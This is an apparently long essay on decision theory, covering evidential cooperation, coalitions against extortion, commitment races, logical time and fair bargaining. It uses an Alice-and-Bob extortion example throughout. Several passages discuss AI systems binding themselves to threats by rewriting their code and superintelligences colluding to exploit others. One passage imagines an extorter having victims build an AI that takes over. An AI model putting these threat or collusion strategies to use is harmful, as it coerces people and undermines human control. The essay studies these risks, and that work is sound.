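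The cooperators also have to decide how much weight to give each agent's values. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise the same weighted sum of everybody's utility functions. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this. It shows that a compromise must be a weighted sum if it ranks one option at least as high as another whenever everyone involved does. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. An agent who gives her own values extra weight has evidence that the others favour theirs, and they all miss some of the gains from cooperation.

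Scaling every utility function to run from 0 to 1 can leave some agents with no reason to cooperate, even though it looks fair. In Oesterheld's example, a millionaire who compromises with a beggar on these terms spends half her resources on his wishes and receives little in return. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone equal gains, though he admits that he has no exact definition of those gains.

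Oesterheld would leave out of the group only agents who don't cooperate in this way at all. An agent who looks for a narrower rule that suits her has reason to expect that similar agents are looking for rules that suit them, and some of those rules would exclude her.

### A formal model

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turned this into a Bayesian game, which is a game whose players are uncertain about each other. Each player is a separate civilisation with a *type*, meaning its values and its circumstances. It knows its own type and has probabilities for the types of the others. If each player's contribution to another's utility simply adds to the rest, a player of type *t* can expect

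EU(*t*) = *u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t′* | *t*) × *u*(*t′*, *t*)

Here *n* is the number of players, *u*(*t′*, *t*) is what a player of type *t′* does for one of type *t*, and *p*(*t′* | *t*) is the probability that a player of type *t* assigns to any other player being of type *t′*. The first term is what the player does for itself, which hardly matters when there are many others doing things for it.

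Treutlein illustrates this with two equally common types of player. A cooperative action is worth 2 to every player, while a selfish one is worth 3 to each player of the actor's own type and nothing to the others. With one other player, selfishness is better even if both make the same choice, because it brings each an average of 4.5, compared with 4 for cooperation. With ten others all making the same choice, cooperation is better, bringing each player 22, compared with an average of 18 for selfishness.

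The gains from compromise shrink if players think that most others share their values. By Treutlein's formulas, when utility grows with the square root of the resources spent, a compromise between two types makes each 41 percent better off if half of the others are of the other type, but only 5 percent better off if a quarter are. When utility grows with the logarithm of resources and there are a billion units to spend, the gains in those two cases are 93 and 30 percent. Players who are certain that everyone shares their values have nothing to trade, but they would still need to coordinate to refuse extortion together. For example, twenty targets who all cared about the same forest would have to find out whether enough of them would refuse.

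A Nash equilibrium holds the other players' choices fixed while one player considers switching, so it can't capture this kind of reasoning. Treutlein uses *dependency equilibria*, a concept from Wolfgang Spohn, the philosopher who had independently reached one of the core ideas of UDT. A dependency equilibrium is a shared set of beliefs about how everyone's choices go together. Each player considers what each possible action would indicate about the others, and every action a player might actually take is at least as good as any alternative. Treutlein shows that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, and so is every definite outcome that is at least as good for all players as some Nash equilibrium.

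Many outcomes are dependency equilibria. Suppose Alice threatens all twenty of her targets unless at least fourteen would refuse. Everyone paying is a dependency equilibrium if each target believes that, if he refused, he would be the only one. Everyone refusing is also one, for instance if each believes that, if he paid, all the others would too. Every outcome in which exactly fourteen refuse is also a dependency equilibrium, and there are 38,760 ways to choose the fourteen. A target can use the model to check that his beliefs are consistent, but not to decide which consistent beliefs to hold.

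Treutlein uses bargaining theory to choose among outcomes. Most of his examples use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over a *disagreement point*, meaning what each would get without an agreement. Agents in ECL don't bargain, but the solution follows from a few plausible axioms, so similar agents might expect each other to settle on it.

### Threats within the compromise

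The disagreement point serves as a baseline here, as the default point did in the definition of extortion, and it is just as hard to choose. One candidate is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player pursues its own values. Another, proposed by John Nash, allows threats, because each player chooses what it would do without an agreement so as to improve its share of the bargain.

One of Treutlein's examples fits the definition of extortion closely. Two players get 3 each if they don't cooperate. One of them can take an action that lowers its own payoff to 2 and the other's to −3. If they bargain from the payoffs of 3, each gets 4. If they bargain from the threatened payoffs instead, the player making the threat gets 4.75 and the victim 2.5, which is less than the 3 the victim would have had with no agreement.

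Treutlein proves that this outcome is also a dependency equilibrium, so players' beliefs can be consistent even if they include giving in to threats. He doubts that threats belong in ECL, because nobody makes an explicit threat there and he thinks it reasonable that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. But this judgement doesn't follow from his model, and he leaves the choice of disagreement point open. He suggests that a 2022 post on threat-resistant bargaining by the forum user Diffractor might help.

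He also asks whether part of the group would do better by leaving. In another example, three players can get 3 each on their own. Two of them can help each other a lot, while the third can do little for anyone. The Nash bargaining solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. The *core* is the set of outcomes that no group has reason to leave. Treutlein proves that it contains at least one outcome if the players' contributions simply add up and outsiders don't threaten those who leave.

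A stable outcome can still be bad for somebody. In another example, the third player gets 15 while the other two act selfishly. When those two cooperate, they raise their payoffs from 5 to 8, and the third player gets at most 5. Alice is in a similar position, since she profits as long as her targets act separately and loses if they combine.

Treutlein's proof doesn't cover Alice's targets, because their contributions aren't additive. Thirteen refusals achieve nothing, but a fourteenth stops the threats. If the threats stop, no group of targets can improve on that outcome. But if Alice might misjudge the targets and make the threat anyway, the fourteen who refuse risk $10,000 each, while the six who would pay risk only $1,000 each, so every target would prefer to be one of the six.

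### How sure a refuser has to be

Suppose again that Alice threatens everyone unless enough targets would refuse, in which case she threatens nobody. Let *q* be the chance that enough others refuse given that Bob refuses, and let *r* be the same chance given that he pays. If too few others refuse, Bob loses $10,000 by refusing and $1,000 by paying. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if

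(1 − *q*) × $10,000 < (1 − *r*) × $1,000

or, put another way, if *q* is above 0.9 + *r*/10. If Bob is certain that the others would fall short if he paid, *r* is zero and *q* must exceed 0.9, as it did when he relied on proofs. If *r* is 0.5, *q* must exceed 0.95.

If *q* equals *r*, Bob learns nothing about the others from his own choice. Unless his refusal would decide the outcome, paying is then at least as good for him as refusing, just as when he took Alice's behaviour as given, and each target gains by leaving refusal to others. To refuse in the hope of deciding the outcome, Bob would have to be more than 90 percent sure that if too few others refuse, they are exactly one short. In a large group he could hardly ever be so sure.

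These requirements are much stricter than the 13 percentage points in Hofstadter's game. Suppose Bob belongs to a large group, considers every share of refusers in it equally likely, and treats his own choice as one sample from the group. He should then think that any other target has a two in three chance of refusing if he refuses, and a one in three chance if he pays. That difference of 33 points would be more than enough to justify sending C in Hofstadter's game, but Alice is deterred only if at least two-thirds of the group refuse. The chance of that is 56 percent if Bob refuses and 11 percent if he pays. He can expect to lose about $4,400 by refusing and about $890 by paying, so he should pay. With these beliefs, refusing would be better only if the threatened harm were less than twice the demand.

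Every additional C is worth another $2 to each participant, but additional refusals are worth nothing until there are enough to make the extortion unprofitable. So the large numbers of agents that make ECL attractive don't help Bob here. If his refusal raised the chance of refusal from 50 to 51 percent for each of a billion targets, and they otherwise chose independently, there would be 10 million more refusers and Alice would still make a profit. Bob's refusal would have to be evidence that most of the group will refuse together.

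The demand itself would also destroy this evidence, as the postal worker's forecast did, because it would show that too few targets would refuse. The calculation can therefore favour refusing only for someone who chooses a policy before any demand arrives or reasons updatelessly afterwards. Following CDT and committing in advance would not help Bob either. Oesterheld notes that such a commitment can secure the cooperation of copies made later, but not of strangers who independently came to think alike.

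### The same reasoning with different stakes

Agents with different values may not give each other evidence this strong. Some critics of ECL suspect that we correlate only with near-copies of ourselves, who would mostly share our goals anyway. Oesterheld doubts this, because agents with almost any goals can use a decision theory such as EDT. He imagines twenty sadists who play Hofstadter's game for hours of torture instead of dollars. If they reason alike, they should cooperate for the same reason that anyone else should. He concedes that there is no agreed theory of how strongly different agents' decisions correlate.

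Even so, agents who reason exactly the same way can reach different answers if they have different amounts to lose. The table shows how sure a target must be before refusing a demand for $1,000.

| Threatened loss | Needed *q* if *r* is 0 | Needed *q* if *r* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **$2,000** | above 50 percent | above 75 percent |
| **$10,000** | above 90 percent | above 95 percent |
| **$100,000** | above 99 percent | above 99.5 percent |

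Oesterheld points out that if you do something only for a particular reason, your choice is no evidence about what agents to whom that reason doesn't apply will do. Bob's refusal is therefore evidence about targets whose stakes would also justify refusing, and much weaker evidence about other targets.

This can undo a coalition even when most of its potential members are willing. Suppose ten of the twenty targets stand to lose $10,000 each, like Bob, and the other ten stand to lose $100,000 each. If all twenty stood to lose $10,000, each would be 95 percent sure that the others would refuse if he did, which is enough for Bob to refuse. The ten with more to lose need to be surer than that, so they pay. Bob can predict this, so he expects at most ten targets to refuse. Alice stops making threats only if at least fourteen refuse, so Bob pays too.

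Treutlein considers a related problem in which some players use another decision procedure and choose independently of the cooperators. In his model, a cooperator only gives each type less weight, according to how many of its members are likely to be cooperators. The proportion of players who cooperate doesn't matter when there are enough players, but it matters a great deal among Alice's targets, because each independent target who pays makes it harder to reach fourteen.

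### Who would rather stay out

If fourteen refusers are enough, six targets can plan to pay and still be protected. Oesterheld discusses a player called Dennis, who hopes to make the rational policy in Hofstadter's game "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to care about his name, but they may share his thought that everybody should cooperate except oneself, so a player called Dana will make an exception for Dana. A target who decides by such reasoning to be one of the six therefore has evidence that similar targets are doing the same. This removes the temptation to free-ride only if the targets' decisions are closely correlated.

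Nor can the refusers shut him out, as cooperators in ECL can, unless Alice is able to tell refusers from payers.

Agents who are good at extortion have a more obvious reason to stay out of a coalition against it. Oesterheld describes a long list of people, each of whom can either keep $2 or benefit those further down by $5. If they don't know their positions, each probably has someone above her, and cooperating is evidence that this person cooperates too. But if they do know, the first person has nobody above her and keeps the money. The second can foresee this and does the same, and so on down the list. Oesterheld applies this to civilisations of unequal power. A civilisation that doesn't know its rank has reason to spare a weaker one it discovers, but one that knows it is the most powerful has no such reason unless it reasons updatelessly. A capable extorter who knows that nobody could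 extort from her is in the same position as the first person on the list. With twenty targets who pay, she would give up $20,000 by joining the coalition and gain no protection.

An agent that doesn't yet know whether it will be an extorter or a target, and that cares only about its own average wealth, has reason to join a coalition against extortion only to the extent that threats will sometimes fail. Extortion that always succeeds just moves money around. Suppose 21 agents know that one of them will become the extorter and that the other twenty will each pay it $1,000. The extorter gains $20,000, so before the roles are assigned, each agent's expected gain is zero. If one target refuses and the extorter punishes it, the group as a whole is $10,500 worse off, or $500 per agent. An agent has an additional reason to join if it minds losing $1,000 more than it would enjoy its one chance in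 21 of gaining $20,000.

Some agents have too little at stake to gain much from a coalition. Deterrence can save a paying target no more than the demand, so if Alice demanded only $10 from someone, under the same threat of losing $10,000, he should refuse only if he is more than 99.9 percent sure that the others will refuse too. A target who owns less than $1,000 would lose less by refusing than by paying, so he will refuse whatever the others do. He needs no coalition, although he counts towards the fourteen. An agent that nobody can threaten gains nothing directly. Oesterheld might reply that this agent's willingness to help targets is evidence that others will help it in some other way. That bargain would cover much more than extortion, and its parties would face all the difficulty of choosing weights.

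### Objections to cooperating at a distance

The oldest objection comes from causal decision theory, under which evidence about strangers is no reason to act if you can't affect them. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30 percent of philosophers would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20 percent would take one. Treutlein mentions a possible answer for people unsure which theory is right, which MacAskill, Aron Vallinder and others developed in 2021. If evidential decision theory (EDT) is right, an agent's choice is evidence about so many others that it may be worth acting on EDT even if one thinks it is probably wrong. This argument gives Bob little reason to do so if he cares only about his own money, since he can save at most $1,000 however many other targets there are.

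Multiplying a tiny correlation by an enormous number of agents also looks like Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an absurdly large reward and relies on the victim's slight doubt that he is lying. Oesterheld replies that the mugger's reward almost certainly won't arrive, while the benefits of ECL probably will. He compares ECL to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Any particular ball is unlikely to be blue, but the box almost certainly contains many blue ones. The comparison applies only to benefits that add up, so it doesn't support refusing when a refusal is useless unless two-thirds of the group refuse.

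Some agents might also correlate negatively with us, so that our cooperation would be evidence that they defect. Oesterheld thinks such agents are rare and shows that there is a limit to how negatively the members of a group can correlate with one another on average. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. Among twenty agents, the average covariance between two choices, which measures how far they move together, can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/76.

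Our ignorance of what distant agents want is a stronger objection to ECL than to refusing extortion. Oesterheld suggests rules of thumb, such as favouring things that many value systems have in common. Someone who refuses extortion needs to know much less about the other targets' values, but still has to guess how much each of them stands to lose.

The most difficult objection concerns where *q* and *r* come from. Treutlein accepts that an agent can't first determine these probabilities and then choose, because the other agents are trying to work out its choice at the same time, and a commitment by one of them may change what the rest should expect. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, wrote that this problem was connected to some of his reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for people. Treutlein answers that people have to form beliefs about other agents even without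 a full solution, and that imagining how those agents would bargain may improve those beliefs. His model also assumes that all players have the same prior probabilities and know that they do. He calls this assumption unrealistic for ECL among humans and is unsure how much of ECL still holds without it.

This means that *q* depends partly on what Alice's targets expect of each other. If they all expect refusal to spread, *q* is high and they are right to refuse, but if they all expect that no one will join a refuser, *q* is low and they are right to pay. Alice benefits from the second expectation, and she may be able to bring it about by committing to punish refusers before her targets have decided to refuse.

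## Extorters who commit first, 2019 to 2026

Any method that lets Bob commit to refusing also lets Alice commit to threatening. She can choose her policy before she knows anything about him, and if she is updateless, she will keep to it after she learns about him, as Fiona keeps to hers. Even Fiona would pay an extorter who was known to punish refusal regardless of what the extorter had predicted.

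In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo describes what happens when both sides can bind themselves in advance. He considers agents he calls consequentialists, who choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. They are bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control whoever commits later. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same.

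Alice and Bob are in much the same position. In the table, a player who "looks" works out the other's policy and then chooses the best reply to it.

| | Bob commits to refusing without looking | Bob looks first |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice commits to threatening without looking** | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 |
| **Alice looks first** | Alice $0, Bob $0 | Depends on who stops looking and commits |

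Each agent wants to be the one who commits while the other observes. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players gain by letting a pot of money grow but each is tempted to take it just before the other does. Agents would do better as a group if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early, when it knows least and is most likely to commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks readers to imagine that she had been able to bind herself to do it.

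He expected the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answered that an AI system could commit itself simply by rewriting its code, might be harder for victims to retaliate against, and might care less about its reputation. He was not certain that the problem was a big one, but by September 2020 he thought it was among the most important things to think about.

### Logical time

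Agents who never meet share no clock, so "first" needs another meaning. Demski (2018), in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, proposes an informal idea of logical time, in which one thing is later than another if it depends on it. A chess player imagines moving her bishop, sees that she would lose, and leaves the bishop where it is. Her real move is logically later than the imagined game, although nobody played that game. Similarly, an agent that predicts another agent's choice places itself later than that choice. Two agents who try to predict each other are competing to be later, but Demski points out that in the game of chicken, there is a sense in which you want to be earlier.

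An extorter born a thousand years after Bob could therefore still commit first, if she settles her policy after a moment's thought and he works out what it is and adapts to it.

Learning about an opponent can harm the learner. Suppose Bob plans to refuse unless Alice would threaten him even if he were going to refuse, and he studies her to find out. If he discovers that she has committed herself, he pays. Alice can foresee this, so she commits herself and collects $1,000. If Bob had been unable to study her, or had resolved to ignore what he found, the same commitment would have cost her $500 and brought her nothing. The information hurts him only because his answer depends on it and Alice can predict how. The better-informed side can therefore lose. In Kokotajlo's example, someone who knows almost nothing commits to a plan that suits him, with war as the alternative, and a well-informed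 coward sees the commitment and goes along.

Committing early is also risky. Demski notes that an agent may predict another wrongly unless it runs the other's whole computation. If Alice commits before she has learned much about her targets, she may lose money because more than two-thirds of them have committed to refusing.

One of Kokotajlo's readers objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side sees it. Throwing out the steering wheel won't make a blindfolded driver swerve. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment, since the driver has decided to act on her existing beliefs and hopes that the other driver will notice. This commitment may be easy for targets of distant extorters, who don't have to ignore a threatening letter that has already arrived. If Bob never thinks about what an unreachable extorter might do, her policy can't influence him,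 and an extorter who knows this has no reason to punish him.

### Priors that do not fit together

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updatelessness, argued in 2024 that UDT does not end the race. An updateless agent has in effect made all its commitments already, but those commitments depend on its *prior*, the probabilities it held before it began to learn. Two agents with different priors may choose policies that are disastrous together.

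Suppose Alice believes that half of all targets have bound themselves to refuse, and that the rest will pay an extorter who is firmly committed. She expects to gain $250 per target by threatening everyone. Bob believes that one extorter in twenty threatens regardless, and that the others threaten only people who would pay. He expects to lose $500 if his policy is to refuse and $1,000 if it is to pay, so he refuses. Both have reasoned correctly from their own priors, but when Alice threatens Bob, he refuses and she carries out the threat, which costs her $500 and him $10,000. Alice would have left Bob alone if she had put the share of refusers at 70 percent, because she would have expected to lose $50 per target, and Bob would have paid if he had put the share of committed extorters at 15 percent.

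Commitments to resist extortion can also lead to war between two sides that only mean to defend themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Many years later they meet, find each other's demands intolerable, and end up in all-out war.

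Armstrong remarks that refusing unfair deals resembles the brinkmanship it opposes. Both a person who refuses a profitable but unfair deal and the threatener in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* are prepared to destroy a deal, at a cost to both sides, in the hope of better terms. Whether the person refusing is resisting brinkmanship or practising it depends on which terms were fair to begin with. Refusing extortion has the same weakness when the parties disagree about the default point. In the earlier example, Alice's pump could save Bob's $10,000 from a flood. If Bob wrongly believes that she would run it anyway to protect her own goods, he rejects her price of $1,000 as extortion. She then lets the flood come, so he loses the $10,000 and she misses a profit of $500.

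Learning more before committing would help, but Soto thinks agents face an unavoidable trade-off between using information and keeping their choices independent of it. His example is counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing the coin land heads. If the trillionth digit of pi replaces the coin, with odd for heads and even for tails, the agent has reason to keep its choice independent of the digit, although knowing the digit could be useful elsewhere. The same trade-off arises with every piece of information. If Bob ignores everything about extorters in order to stay firm, he will keep refusing even if half of them threaten regardless, in which case refusing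 costs him $5,000 on average and paying only $1,000.

An agent can't avoid exploitation by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would still depend on everything it had learned, and others could exploit that.

Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't refuse to learn things. They react to new information as their past selves would have wanted, so it shouldn't harm them. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn whatever it likes, but replied that it must still use its prior to decide which later actions will depend on what it learns, and that agents with different priors will decide differently. He also doubts that greater intelligence makes this easier. Getting better at the board game Go makes it easier to beat an ordinary human, but not to beat a copy of oneself. Soto thinks that reaching a good bargain with an equally capable agent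 is more like playing the copy, and he doubts that most superintelligent AI systems would easily manage it.

### Could extorters combine?

Payor's lemma can coordinate extorters as well as targets, but extorters may need less coordination. Suppose twenty extorters have one target each, and no target can tell which extorters would carry out their threats. With Bob's stakes, a target pays if he thinks more than one threat in ten is real. Three committed extorters are enough to make all twenty threats effective, and the other seventeen can bluff. By comparison, the targets of a single extorter needed fourteen refusers out of twenty.

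Extorters also have less reason than targets to rely on others to commit. A committed extorter spends nothing as long as everybody pays, and she loses only $500 if her target refuses, whereas a target who refuses as part of a failed coalition loses $10,000. If targets learn to recognise bluffers, bluffing stops working, and each extorter has her own reason to commit.

Extorters, however, compete for the same money. If ten of them each demand $1,000 from Bob, paying them all would take everything he has. That is no better for him than refusing the first and being punished, so he has no reason to pay. To avoid this, extorters would have to divide up the targets or limit their total demands, and an extorter who took more than her share would spoil the arrangement for the rest. Targets don't have this problem, because one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's.

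As in ECL, an extorter who might herself be threatened has some reason to hold back, but an extorter who knows she is the most powerful lacks that reason. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, one commenter imagined a top tier of superintelligences that cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else. Kokotajlo compared them to the elites of human societies, whose rule he thought was typically not that bad. The commenter answered that present-day exploiters have to keep their victims alive to work and happy enough not to rebel. A future extorter might demand that its victims build an AI system loyal to it and let that system take over.

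### Whether the two sides are symmetrical

Defenders of refusal can point out that an extorter loses by carrying out a threat. Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* makes this loss part of the definition of extortion. But if Alice has already bound herself to punish whatever happens, the $500 she would lose can no longer deter her. She has to weigh that loss against what she expects to collect only when she is deciding whether to bind herself.

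At that stage the costs favour Alice, because a clash costs her $500 and Bob $10,000. Threatening regardless is profitable for her as long as fewer than two-thirds of her targets have committed to refusing. Refusing regardless is the better policy for Bob only if fewer than one in ten extorters have committed to threatening, assuming that the others threaten every payer. Alice can therefore face a much larger share of committed opponents than Bob can before her policy stops being worthwhile. Her limit is higher than his whenever the threatened harm is greater than the demand and the cost of punishment combined.

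Another argument against extortion is that it wastes value. When the demand is for money, value is wasted only if the target refuses and the extorter carries out her threat. Either side could prevent this by backing down, so the waste is a reason for somebody to yield but doesn't determine who. The argument is stronger when the extorter demands something worth more to the target than to her, such as an heirloom that he values at $1,000 and she can sell for $200. No voluntary trade would transfer the heirloom to her. Agents who had to choose a rule before knowing which role they would play would therefore have a reason to prohibit such demands. An extorter who already knows her role, and cares only about her own wealth, has no reason to care about the $800 loss.

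A more solid difference is that extortion needs targets who give in. If nobody does, an extorter gains nothing, however early she commits. Refusers don't need anyone to give in, because a refuser has everything he wanted if nobody threatens him. Yudkowsky concluded from this kind of reasoning that commitment races occur only between agents who will "act like idiots" when somebody appears to be committed. He proposed turning down unfair demands just often enough that making them brings no gain.

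Bob's policy of refusing protects him from extorters who foresee it, but not from one who has already committed. Kokotajlo remarked that nobody can exploit a rock, but other agents can still do nasty things to it. Another participant added that an extorter who carries out an unprofitable threat isn't obviously being stupid, because she is keeping a commitment that looked profitable when she made it. Fiona's defenders use the same argument to justify refusing after the letter arrives. If having a good policy justifies Bob in refusing after the threat arrives, it can also justify Alice in punishing him after he refuses. UDT supports both if each policy looked best from the agent's prior.

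The difference between the two sides therefore depends on what extorters expect when they commit. Kokotajlo thinks that few real agents are consequentialists in his sense. People and other creatures begin life with habits, such as anger at exploitation, that served their ancestors well. An extorter who expects to meet many agents with such habits has little to gain by threatening regardless and may end up in many fights. He suspects that these considerations favour fairness overall, but isn't confident enough to call the problem solved. Dai said he had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others had got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a basic structural issue he did not know how to resolve.

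### Commitments that leave room to learn

One of Soto's readers proposed designing a decision theory so that no information can harm an agent who uses it, and other agents don't lose by learning about that agent. The agent first looks for a joint plan that both sides would consider fair. If it discovers that the other side has committed to taking advantage of it, it accepts some risk of a clash rather than just making the best reply, to give the other side reason to regret the commitment.

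This addresses the harm that comes from learning. Bob can study Alice without becoming a reliable payer, and if she foresees this, she has no reason to rush to commit. But an extorter who committed earlier, expecting to meet payers, will still punish him, and two agents with different ideas of fairness will still clash. Soto answered that only a completely updateless agent could be immune to harmful information, and that such an agent would permanently depend on its prior.

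Another reader preferred to be updateless about observations but not about the results of one's own calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and the reader was willing to accept some losses in return. Bob would refuse a threat that arrived in the post, but he would pay if he worked out by pure reasoning that Alice had committed to threatening him. Alice would therefore still gain by being earlier in logical time.

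Bob might also make his commitment conditional, refusing unless he meets some special kind of extorter that he hasn't thought of yet. Kokotajlo replied that choosing the exceptions raises the original problem again. While listing them, Bob may realise that a certain extorter will threaten him whatever he does. A coward would make an exception for her, and that exception is what makes her commitment profitable.

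A more promising version allows exceptions only for good reasons. One commenter suggested that agents could commit in advance to a bargaining procedure. When they met, they would agree on a description of the world and apply a bargaining solution to it. An agent could depart from the procedure if the other side offered reasons that convinced a trusted "deliberation module", a part of the agent that weighs arguments. Kokotajlo liked the idea but thought the module must not itself be a coward or a bully. He thought it should reason about universal principles and natural points of agreement, not about which answer leads to the best outcome given the agent's current beliefs.

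This deals with clashes between agents who mean well. The two AI systems could discover that they define bullying differently, and Alice could show Bob that she really wouldn't have run the pump for nothing. It also gives a committed extorter no advantage, since "I have already committed" is not the kind of reason the module should accept, though she may still carry out her threat. Agents without contact can't offer each other reasons, so each would have to imagine what the other would say.

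Another protocol would make every commitment wait before it becomes binding. After the delay, each party could confirm or withdraw its commitment depending on what the others had decided. Two drivers who had thrown out their steering wheels at the same moment could get them back. But the delay has to be mandatory, and the protocol's proposer acknowledged that it would create new races.

### Open-minded updatelessness

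An agent that commits early may not have thought of an important possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider what the agent should do when it later thinks of that possibility. Their example is a game of chicken against a driver who can predict the agent, and it applies to Bob with the same proportions.

Suppose Bob has only ever imagined extorters who threaten people they expect to pay. He commits to refusing and expects no threats. Then Alice threatens him, and he realises that some extorters may threaten regardless. A *closed-minded* agent ignores this discovery and keeps to its policy. An ordinary agent that updated on the threat would conclude that Alice is almost certainly such an extorter, and would pay. An *open-minded* updateless agent asks what probability it should have given to such extorters before any threat arrived, and follows the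 policy that would have been best given that probability.

Bob pays if he decides that he should have said more than 10 percent. At 20 percent, for example, refusing would have cost him $2,000 on average, while paying would have cost $1,000. At 5 percent, he refuses, even though he is now nearly sure that Alice will punish him. Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent could estimate the probability by considering how evolution and similar processes shape the reasoning of the agents it might meet.

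An extorter can take advantage of this. If Alice is an ordinary extorter and predicts that a threat will bring Bob to 20 percent, she has a reason to threaten him, and he loses $1,000. She would have left him alone if he were closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best according to its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They describe a second version of their theory, which returns to the old policy whenever revising it would let others exploit the agent. They prefer the version that sometimes leaves the agent open to exploitation, because they don't think avoiding exploitation justifies following a policy that the agent now considers worse.

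Demski defended open-mindedness in August 2024 with a variation on counterfactual mugging. The man with the coin returns a week later and asks for another $100 based on the same toss. An agent that never revises its original prior still gives the toss even odds, so it should pay again. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a forum reference page that Demski last edited in May 2026, makes the more general point that UDT works well in clearly defined problems that are likely under its prior, but in some senses doesn't learn. Open-minded versions allow some changes to the prior without a full update on the evidence.

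Open-mindedness answers the complaint that early commitments lock in early ignorance, but it does much less about the race to commit first. Macé and colleagues recognise that an open-minded agent may sometimes want to become closed-minded, for instance because a fixed policy is easier for others to simulate and is therefore a more effective commitment. Soto thinks that open-mindedness does not change the trade-off between learning and firmness, and only helps to identify which partial commitments currently look safe. One of his readers replied that if an agent knows a specific reason why staying open-minded would hurt it, the theory can account for that reason. Without such a reason, the reader thought it arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does more harm than good.

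Targets who hope to refuse together have another problem, because each must choose a revised prior alone. Suppose Alice threatens all twenty targets. Thirteen decide they should have assigned a probability of 5 percent to extorters who threaten regardless, while seven decide on 15 percent. The seven pay, leaving thirteen who refuse, one fewer than would have deterred an ordinary extorter.

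## Refusing only as often as deterrence needs, 2013 to 2026

A target who always refuses loses everything if an extorter has already committed herself or if the two sides disagree about what counts as extortion. Since 2013, people on LessWrong have looked for policies under which the target sometimes gives in, but too rarely for an unfair demand to be worth making.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky describes two agents who can read each other's code and will play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Mutual cooperation in all four rounds gives each agent 12 points, and mutual defection gives each 8. One agent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if the other cooperates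 in all four, which would give the first agent 14 points and the other 9. Yudkowsky thinks the other should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because nobody would offer 12 to an agent that accepts 9.

Two agents can disagree about fairness without either trying to exploit the other. Suppose the first thinks 12 points each is fair, while the second thinks it should get 13 and the first 11. If both hold out, each gets 8. If the first accepts 11, it gives everyone it deals with a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky suggested that the first agent could instead accept 10 points if the second gets only 11. Both would then get more than 8, but the second would get less than the 12 it could have had by agreeing to an even split.

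Each agent could list such compromises, starting with the result it considers fair and getting steadily worse for both sides. For example, an agent might list 100 points each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Unless the agents' ideas of fairness differ greatly, the lists should meet. The 2013 rule still excluded paying a blackmailer, because payment leaves the blackmailer better off than no deal and the target worse off.

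Armstrong proposed in the comments that each agent should get what the *other* considers its fair share. In the example, the first would get 11 and the second 12, which is better for both than Yudkowsky's 10 and 11. Neither can gain by exaggerating, because an agent's idea of fairness affects only what the other receives. But this also means that an agent loses nothing by being harsh, and one reader pointed out that it could threaten to lower its estimate of the other's fair share. Another thought that a tiny penalty for each departure from fairness would be enough to prevent this, and that the penalty could shrink towards zero as agents came to trust each other's code.

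The 2017 post *Cooperative Oracles* generalised Yudkowsky's idea to any number of players by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

### Accepting by chance

Sometimes there is no compromise to accept. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can only accept or reject the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

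Yudkowsky gave a solution in a later work of fiction, in which children divide twelve sweets. If one child offers to keep 7 and give away 5, the other should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 sweets, and would have done better by proposing an even split. If the proposer wants to keep 8, the probability should be below 6/8 by a slightly larger margin, so that greedier proposals do worse. In general, if a fair share is *F* and the proposer wants to keep *k*, the other should accept with a probability just under *F*/*k*.

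Here, random acceptance allows the intermediate bargains required in the 2013 post. Someone who considers $5 out of $10 fair but is offered $4 would get nothing by always refusing. By accepting five times in six, they get about $3.33 on average, and the proposer still gains nothing by being greedy. If the proposer honestly thought the split was fair, the disagreement wastes a sixth of the money on average instead of all of it.

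A LessWrong reader suggested accepting with a probability equal to the fraction offered. The proposer still does best by offering half, but this rule rejects far more often than Yudkowsky's, which accepts as often as it can without rewarding the proposer for offering less than half. The reader's rule accepts $4 out of $10 only 40 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent under Yudkowsky's, and $1 only 10 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent.

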